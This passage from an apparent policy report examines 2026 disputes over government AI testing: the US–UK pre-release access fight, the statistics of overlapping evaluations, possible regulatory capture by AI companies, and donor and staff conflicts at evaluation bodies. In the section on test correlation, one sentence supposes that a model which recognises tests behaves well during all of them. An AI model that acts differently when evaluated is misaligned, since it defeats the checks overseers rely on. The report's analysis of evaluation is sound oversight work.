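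The NSA's secret knowledge of hacking may also let the security agencies catch problems the institute's tests would miss. But the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies' tests differ from the institute's or repeat them.

By October the dispute was also about who managed the institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing *The Information*, says the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department. But a senior Commerce official said Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the institute.

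If the Commerce official is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the institute in June, when he reportedly told it to stop publishing. That would mean the two testing efforts shared a manager and still interfered with each other. The transfer could reduce repetition by putting the same people in charge of both, but it would also move the institute's leaders further from the civilian agency that employs them. It is unclear whether the transfer went ahead as planned. ABC News said in November only that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

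### The request to test before Britain

The overlap between the American and British governments caused a more public dispute. On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. They cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

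The request came from Cairncross's office, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The senior official told *Politico* that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House did not reply to *Politico* or Bloomberg, so this explanation comes from one unnamed person. The policy can't be very old, since the two countries' institutes tested new models together in 2024.

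Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible. It declined to comment to *Politico*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the reports don't establish whether it withheld anything.

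Henry de Zoete, head of the British institute, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Narayan privately lobbied the administration. On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that developers could then share models with the British again without getting into trouble at home. Butcher writes that the restored access also covered Google DeepMind, which the September reports had not mentioned.

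Narayan confirmed the reversal the following day and said the UK had worked closely with the US to keep its access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" about testing the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A month later the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so access resumed for at least one of the company's models.

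The American case for going first has some merit. A model that is very good at hacking could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional organisation that holds it could leak it. A government may also want to repair its own networks before anyone else learns what the model can do to them.

However, the White House asked for more than a head start on repairs, because a British test that has to wait for an American one may not happen before release. Companies often release a model within days of the last outside test. The American institute had also stopped publishing its findings by then. If the request had stood, the public could have lost the British institute's reports, which were the only detailed government reports on unreleased American models.

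### When is a second test worth having?

Whether repeated testing is wasteful depends on how similar the tests are. Suppose two evaluators test a model with a dangerous ability, and each has a hypothetical 30% chance of missing it.

If the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss the danger is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they are identical, the second always fails when the first does, and the chance stays at 30%. Real tests fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the chance that each test misses and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their failures, then:

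**Chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

The first term is the result for unrelated tests, and the second adds the joint failures caused by a shared weakness. With *p* at 0.3 and *ρ* at 0.5, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195.

| How the tests relate | Correlation | Both miss | Extra dangers the second test catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 0 | 9% | 21 |
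| Some shared weaknesses | 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5 |
| Identical | 1 | 30% | 0 |

A second evaluation is therefore most useful when its method differs from that of the first. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the second evaluator has a 65% chance of missing a danger that the first missed, even though it misses only 30% of dangers overall. A second evaluator that deliberately looks where the first did not could make the correlation negative and bring that chance below 30%.

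The same calculation shows when a government should improve one test instead of paying for another. Two tests with a correlation of 0.5 both miss the danger 19.5% of the time, so the government would do better to have both teams work on a single test if that test would miss it 15% of the time. If the teams' methods are really different, the single test would have to miss the danger less than 9% of the time to beat two separate tests.

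No one seems to have published an estimate of this correlation for real tests of frontier models. It is probably well above zero, because evaluators have much in common. They often test the same version of a model, supplied by the same company for the same few days. More than one government uses SecureBio's questions, and many teams run their tests on the UK institute's free software. Sharing software is less of a problem than sharing questions, but an error in the software could affect every team that uses it. A model that recognises tests might also behave well in all of them, even if the tests look different to the testers.

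On the other hand, two teams with different interests can interpret the same evidence differently, and that may be as useful as running a different test. The joint investigation of July's failed cyber test, for example, produced competing explanations of why newer models behaved better.

The calculation leaves out false alarms. If two evaluators each wrongly report a danger in 5% of harmless models, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will raise a false alarm for almost 10% of harmless models. Somebody then has to work out who is right, which takes time and may delay a harmless product. Most people would accept the extra work and possible delay when the danger is as serious as a biological weapon, but they might not for a minor fault.

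### What repetition costs

The main drawback of repeating work is probably that it ties up skilled people. METR and the EU AI Office's evaluation unit are both too small to spare a team to confirm another group's findings. Building a test can take longer than running it. The Americans might spend months building their own equivalent of the UK institute's Zero Energy range. Borrowing the British one would save that time but leave both governments with the same blind spots. An institute with a small budget will usually have to borrow.

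Companies also lose time. For each outside test, they may have to prepare a version of the model without safeguards, arrange secure access and have engineers answer questions. A large company spends little on this compared with training, but the engineers who can help are often the ones trying to finish the model. A smaller developer would find several such tests much harder to manage.

Conflicting demands are harder to fix with money. In September a company could not honour both its understanding with the UK institute and the White House's request, and Anthropic appears to have chosen the White House. Both arrangements were at least formally voluntary, and a conflict between legal duties would be worse. The EU AI Office can now demand access to a model, and the US government has already used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. They have not yet acted on the same model, but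 if they did, its developer might have to break one jurisdiction's law to obey the other's.

Requirements to report incidents have multiplied too. The EU Code and California already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and New York's will apply from January. On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A single incident could therefore require four reports to four authorities, with different deadlines and perhaps different definitions of a reportable incident. A fourth copy of the same report is unlikely to reveal anything new, unlike a second test with a new method, but each authority may need its own copy before it can act.

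## Have AI companies captured the making of safety standards?

AI companies supply the models, many of the test methods and sometimes the first draft of a rule, so they have many chances to shape safety standards for their own benefit. Critics often call the result regulatory capture. Public evidence shows that the companies have a great deal of influence and that some have tried to weaken particular rules. It does not show that they control the process, and in June 2026 the US government forced one of the largest companies to withdraw its best models.

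### What capture means

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which officials then design and run mainly for the industry's benefit. Established firms especially want protection from new competitors, for example through a licence that is slow and expensive to get. Each firm gains enough from such a rule to have good reason to pay lobbyists for it. Millions of customers share the cost, so each loses too little to organise against it.

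*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that most people who warn of capture in AI policy have this version in mind. Later scholars widened the original idea to include rules that are too weak or unenforced, and described subtler ways for an industry to get what it wants. In information capture, officials depend on the industry for facts or receive more technical material than they can check. In cultural capture, officials come to see problems as the industry does because they share a background with its leaders, know them socially or admire them.

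Neither kind of capture requires bribery or even bad faith. Both are plausible in AI, where policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that these companies have interests of their own.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission, reasoning that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost in name only. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission. But it records only one interested observer's expectations, and the commission's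 decisions would be much better evidence.

Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, sets a higher standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture has to show three things:

1. There is a public interest that the regulation ought to serve.
2. The regulation, as written or as applied, has consistently or repeatedly moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
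3. The industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

The first condition is hard to meet. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals, including fairness, innovation and legal certainty. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong, and suggests identifying the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed. Using legislation this way works reasonably well in Europe, where the AI Act sets out what the rules are for. The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, so people who accuse a company of distorting policy there often disagree about what the policy should have been.

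Ordinary lobbying meets only part of the third condition, since a company can lobby hard and lose, or win a rule that also serves the public. Government testers need developers' help to do their work, and this cooperation becomes evidence of capture only if the resulting rules repeatedly favour the company at the public's expense.

### What experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues did the most careful study of how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, grantmakers, and think tank staff from the United States, the EU and Britain. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

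| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Paying for laboratories and computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to a famous chief executive |
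| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund friendly candidates |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 | Large numbers of comments on a NIST document |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about the companies' influence. Contrary to Stigler's theory, most feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them doubted that companies wanted such protection yet, because their products were not profitable. That argument is weaker now that Congress is considering special duties for developers with revenues above $5 billion.

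One of the congressional staffers gave a more durable explanation of why a large company might support regulation. If the law requires what the company already does, it will spend little on compliance, while its competitors have to catch up. The spread of the frontier safety framework from company policy into law fits this explanation, but it would also fit if legislators had simply copied the only detailed practice they could find.

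The table shows how many interviewees thought each channel important, which is a poor guide to how well it works. Donations, which fewer people mentioned, could matter more than dinners. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted answers they would not otherwise have given. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues deliberately left out the possible benefits of industry influence. They did the interviews before any of the main laws on frontier models took effect, so they could learn almost nothing about enforcement. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which funded the study and also works for governments on AI.

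### Lobbying, campaign money and public comments

According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI in 2023 with industry. Civil society groups have less access. But some of the imbalance would exist under any system, because companies that must follow a rule have more questions about it than anyone else.

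Companies and their owners also spend money on elections. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), report that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They also describe a political fund, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, with tens of millions of dollars pledged to promote "industry-friendly policies". The aim of the fund's backers is fairly clear, but Musk's is less clear because the government also regulates his car and rocket companies.

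Birhane and colleagues sorted industry influence into 27 mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to shape the debate, or to avoid or reinterpret existing laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They urge the public to treat the problem as an emergency, but state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The count depends on what journalists choose to cover, and it includes lobbying whether or not it succeeded.

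Newer work on written comments gives some evidence against information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from American agencies. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's.

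Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to the agencies, not what officials read or acted on. They cite earlier studies in which businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules, so a company may be persuasive without citing sources. Their results also apply only to public consultations, and several of the most important decisions on frontier models in 2026 had none.

### The White House framework

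The framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which the White House completed in August 2026, is one of those decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft in late July and sent edits, according to a *Politico* report cited in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). A White House official told *Politico* that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than these three. On 4 August officials briefed a wider group.

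*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that only a handful of companies attended. Forlini's account of the same meeting includes some smaller companies, so size alone may not have decided who could attend. Still, most small developers had to plan around rules they could not read.

Some developers of open-weight models also objected that the framework reportedly covers only closed models. They feared that customers would see closed models as "government-approved" and avoid open ones. Companies that wanted a review did not know whether they could submit an open model. Other observers expected the exclusion to help open developers, who would face fewer obstacles in catching up with the leaders. Both effects are possible, and nobody has published evidence of which is larger.

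The reports establish that three leading companies had a chance to change the text while most of their competitors couldn't see it. This is unfair to the competitors, whatever the companies did with the chance. It is only a suspicion that they used it to shut rivals out or weaken the review. It is impossible to check whether the rules changed in their favour because both their edits and the final text are secret.

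At least one of the reported terms would burden large developers by limiting their own employees' access to a model while the government examined it. A company that uses its newest model for its own research would lose a good deal of work. It might have accepted this in return for something else, but the provision is odd in a text that the companies supposedly wrote for themselves.

### Anthropic's draft bill

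On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have required outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risks. It also set a similar threshold of casualties or damage for government action. The two texts differ much more on what the government could do next:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
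|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary can suspend it for up to 45 days, then issue longer orders that the company can challenge in court | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
| Evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Future standards | A new official writes detailed rules | The department can't set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe |
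| State powers | States can't add new duties in the areas the bill covers | States lose their laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The court would have to decide every question without deferring to the government or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

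Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Under the draft, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would also have had to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This requirement is a useful safeguard, but an evaluator chosen for its leniency may be slow to recognise a risk as imminent.

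Anthropic had some good reasons for wanting a court involved. In June, the government had forced it to suspend its two best models without having to convince a judge. Protection from arbitrary orders is in the public interest too. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research. But requiring the court to weigh the harm on only one side is hard to defend as a protection for the public.

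Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its published ideas in legal form. He said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and promised to revise that wording. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it will settle for.

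EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei added on 7 December that he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone further than it should have. If so, the draft is weaker evidence of what he intended, though his company still wrote it and gave it to legislators.

The draft therefore shows a company deliberately trying to shape a law that would govern it, but it does not show capture, because Congress has not adopted the text. Whether the draft would have moved the rules away from the public interest depends partly on what it is compared with. It is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in the ways that matter most to safety advocates, but it would have required outside evaluation, which neither California nor New York does. Without the leak, legislators might have taken the draft as the position of the industry's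 most safety-minded company, and few outsiders would have had the chance to object.

### Sacks against Amodei

In late November, Amodei proposed much stricter legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

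*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Within about six weeks, critics had accused Anthropic both of proposing rules that were too weak and of using strict rules to serve itself.

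Sacks was making Stigler's argument, which has some merit. A large company can afford lawyers, secure offices for evaluators and a team to write risk assessments far more easily than a start-up can. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and economists are right to be wary when the leading firms in a market agree to slow down.

However, the plan would also put Anthropic at a considerable disadvantage. The company with the strongest model would be the first required to wait, and a competitor a few months behind could use the time to catch up. Foreign developers might not have to wait at all. The duties would apply to frontier laboratories, and few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, nevertheless argues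 that in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors.

Sacks's charge fails the three-part test for now. The plan is public, no legislature has enacted it, and nobody has produced evidence that Amodei's real purpose was to hold back rivals. The charge would become more convincing if Congress passed a version of the plan that kept the expensive paperwork and dropped the parts that restrain the leading companies.

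### Three other decisions

The test is also useful for some earlier decisions that did change the rules or what the public could learn:

| Decision | Shift away from the public interest | Companies' part | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third draft of the EU Code, 2025 | Signatories no longer had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination | Google and Microsoft requested the change in identical words | Whether the request caused it |
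| California's and New York's laws, 2025 | Legislators dropped compulsory outside audits | Industry had strongly opposed a stricter Californian bill | Who asked for the audits to go |
| Halt to the US institute's reports, 2026 | The public lost findings on unreleased American models | None publicly known | Whether any company wanted this |

The EU case comes closest to capture, because the AI Act provides a public interest to measure against and the companies' request is on record. But the case involves one change in one draft, and the definition of capture requires a consistent or repeated pattern. The final Code also requires outside evaluation, which the industry had fought. In the American institute's case, the known orders came from the White House. Officials may have had the companies in mind, but a government can damage its own testing body without industry's help.

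### When governments and companies act against type

In the summer of 2026, the American government restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be difficult to explain if the companies had captured American policy. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, one venture capitalist called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors because delays controlled by the government could lower the value of AI companies. Sacks, a prominent ally of the industry, publicly opposed the restrictions but could not prevent them.

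These actions are strong evidence that companies don't get whatever they want, but weaker evidence that policy served the public. A government can be hostile to a company one month and let it edit a draft the next, and a secret process allows favours as well as punishments. Capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense is a consistent tilt towards the industry. The administration's record that summer was far from consistent, and five Democratic senators complained in August that its approach was "unpredictable".

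Some companies have also asked for binding rules. In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse California's SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. The law exposes the company to penalties and requires it to report serious incidents that it might rather keep quiet.

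The burden on Anthropic was modest, though, because its safety framework had been public for two years before the bill required one. Its record on the stricter SB 1047 is more mixed. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company helped get the bill revised and then told the governor that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. One could conclude that Anthropic weakened the bill and then took credit for supporting it, or that it used its expertise to fix a flawed bill.

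A company's comfort with a rule does not show that it has a bad motive. Carpenter and Moss criticise a similar inference about American limits on cotton dust in factories. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and an economist concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. The firms may instead have got used to the rule, or it may have survived because any change is hard to get through Congress and the public liked it.

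Those who allege capture have interests of their own. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) asked groups that had taken part in making 41 rules and guidance documents at the US Food and Drug Administration whether industry had captured the process. She gave them all the same definition of capture. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say yes, even when they were describing the same rule as groups that said no.

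Something similar seems to be happening in AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, objected to the August framework because only technology companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the same framework a "de facto licensing regime" and feared it would be more burdensome than anything under President Biden. Both complaints can be correct, since a secret rule might do little for safety and still be expensive for a newcomer to follow. But neither critic could read the text, so they were mostly judging how the White House had made the rules.

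Private interests other than AI companies might also bend a standard in their favour. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have something to lose from AI, and these groups are well organised. A regulator that blocked a safe medical model to protect doctors' incomes would also be failing the public, but anyone looking only for the AI industry's influence would miss the cause.

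## Do private funding and staff moves compromise the institutes?

Wealthy donors, as well as AI companies, influence safety standards. They fund much of the nonprofit research on AI safety and some of the people who advise American legislators on it. At least one of the largest donors has also invested in an AI company. Several leading experts at the government institutes and nonprofits used to work for the companies they now examine.

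These funding ties and staff moves are conflicts of interest because they give people with a duty to be impartial a reason not to be. Proving that they biased anyone's work would require evidence that the money or the job changed a finding or a rule. The public record contains many conflicts but very little such evidence.

### RAND and the Biden order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. One section required NIST to develop safety standards and developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND had helped with the order, and days before Biden signed it, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed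 fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

That year RAND accepted $16 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April, which Matheny put into a policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose.

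*Politico* reported on these links that December. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about them the following September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter is openly partisan and treats AI safety as a pretext for censorship, but it collects the main facts. RAND staff had reportedly given the White House "substantial" written drafts. By Cruz's account, the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress six weeks earlier. While RAND was helping with the order, Matheny was one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic, and Tasha McCauley, who also worked at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board.

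A RAND spokesperson described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND maintains in *How We're Funded* that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever sponsors it. Open Philanthropy explained the April gift by praising Matheny's earlier work on technology and security. The foundation's communications director called its view of AI's promise and risks "common-sense" and said that leaders across the political spectrum shared it (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*).

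RAND clearly influenced the order, but it is much less clear that the gifts influenced RAND's advice. The larger gift came in the month Biden signed the order, so it probably paid for little of the drafting, though the April gift could have paid for some. The order also imposed reporting duties on Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. Cruz thought such rules protect established companies by discouraging newcomers, but he offered no evidence that RAND would have given different advice without the gifts. He had a better point about openness, because the public learned from the press, not the White House, who had helped write the order.

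A related dispute concerned public money. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for the new US institute. They objected that NIST had not announced an open competition or explained how it would choose recipients. They also thought AI safety research was often self-referential and had faced too little criticism from outside experts. An open competition would have given researchers outside the usual circle a chance to apply, though it would not have guaranteed better research. The same objection could be made to the UK institute, which two months later paid Rethink Priorities for test tasks without inviting other bids.

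### Privately paid fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, trains people with technical knowledge, places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or two, and pays them. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) shows that Horizon still provides a full-time salary and benefits.

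Open Philanthropy set up the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for its first class in 2022. Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. Many fellows stay in government after the fellowship ends.

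Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls this a conflict of interest in which the AI industry puts its own staff into Congress. That isn't quite accurate, because the main donor, Moskovitz, is a philanthropist and not an AI company. But he had a stake in Anthropic, and some fellows have worked on subjects that matter to AI companies. One supported limits on chip exports while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office around the time he introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the *Examiner* asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

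Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the *Chronicle* that it refuses money from anyone who seems to want a specific policy outcome. A person close to Horizon said that fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

These replies deal well with the charge that donors give the fellows orders. But a donor can also affect policy by choosing which expertise to fund. A busy congressional office that gets a free specialist in advanced AI will probably do more work on advanced AI, whatever the specialist believes. Zwetsloot himself says that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that the government needs its own permanent experts.

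Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and the lender often keeps paying their salaries. While working in Biden's White House, Matheny used this law to bring in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The *Examiner* concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

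### Who pays in 2026

RAND had revenue of about $470 million in its 2025 financial year. Federal agencies supplied about 71% of this, gifts and foundations about a fifth, and private companies, including Microsoft's Dutch arm, less than 1%. RAND's donors include a fund that follows recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. RAND is large enough that it probably doesn't need any single donor to survive, but a donor could still be very important to its AI work. Government money could also make RAND cautious, since its clients include the NSA, which now decides which models need special handling.

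METR relies on donations from a wider group, including the Audacious Project (a fundraising programme run by the conference organiser TED), foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and Pew, and people from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK institute also contributes, and METR earns a little from its EU contract. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its supporters. Its ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies does not mention former employees or outside investors, who may own just as many shares.

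Coefficient still has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz gave his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. If Anthropic does well, he should no longer profit personally, but the charity will have more to give away. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient and led or co-led it until 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is on Coefficient's board. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

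Much more money from AI companies may be coming. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported in September that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could, by one estimate, create $370 billion in charitable assets. Paying out a tenth of that each year would produce $37 billion, compared with the roughly $7 billion Coefficient has directed in its history. Only part of the new money would go to AI safety. But Semafor expects much of the total to go through Coefficient, which it calls a favourite of Anthropic executives, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

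The news site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' share prices. An evaluator whose donors hold Anthropic shares would have a reason to hesitate to publish something that could halve the shares' value, even if no donor applied pressure. A fall in share prices could also cut an evaluator's income just when a company was in trouble and needed scrutiny.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes another worry among possible recipients, who remember that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 led to demands that charities return its money. Gifts of honestly earned shares don't carry that risk, but a charity that relies on them to hire staff could still have to lay people off.

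### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano has worked on nearly every side of these partnerships. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded ARC, whose evaluation team became METR. He was also one of the first members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. In April 2024 he became the US institute's head of AI safety, and NIST said he would design and run tests of frontier models.

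Some NIST staff reportedly threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment. VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, said the staff feared that his links to effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has put a lot of money into AI safety. Divyansh Kaushik, from the Federation of American Scientists, argued that Christiano was well qualified for part of the institute's work.

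Christiano returned to ARC as its director in August 2026 but remained a senior adviser to the US institute. A month later he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining that board as well. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and will receive Transluce's full findings from its work at the company.

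As a government adviser, Christiano must recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. This strict rule prevents the most obvious abuse, an OpenAI board member helping to judge the models of OpenAI or its rivals, but it also keeps the institute from using him for the work it hired him to do. The announcement doesn't specify whether he may advise on guidelines that would apply to every developer, or how he will keep what he knows about the government's tests of other companies separate from his work for OpenAI.

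His wife, Ajeya Cotra, works at METR, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. If she works on the OpenAI assessment, METR should say so in its report.

None of this shows that Christiano has favoured OpenAI. In November he said on a podcast that there was a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, and a company would be very unlikely to ask a board member to say that. OpenAI may also be safer with a director who can tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one. But outsiders have no good way to check how he uses his influence, because most of the committee's work is private.

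### Collin Burns

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lasted less than a week as head of the US institute in April 2026. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) says he was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and the Commerce Department praised his "scientific leadership".

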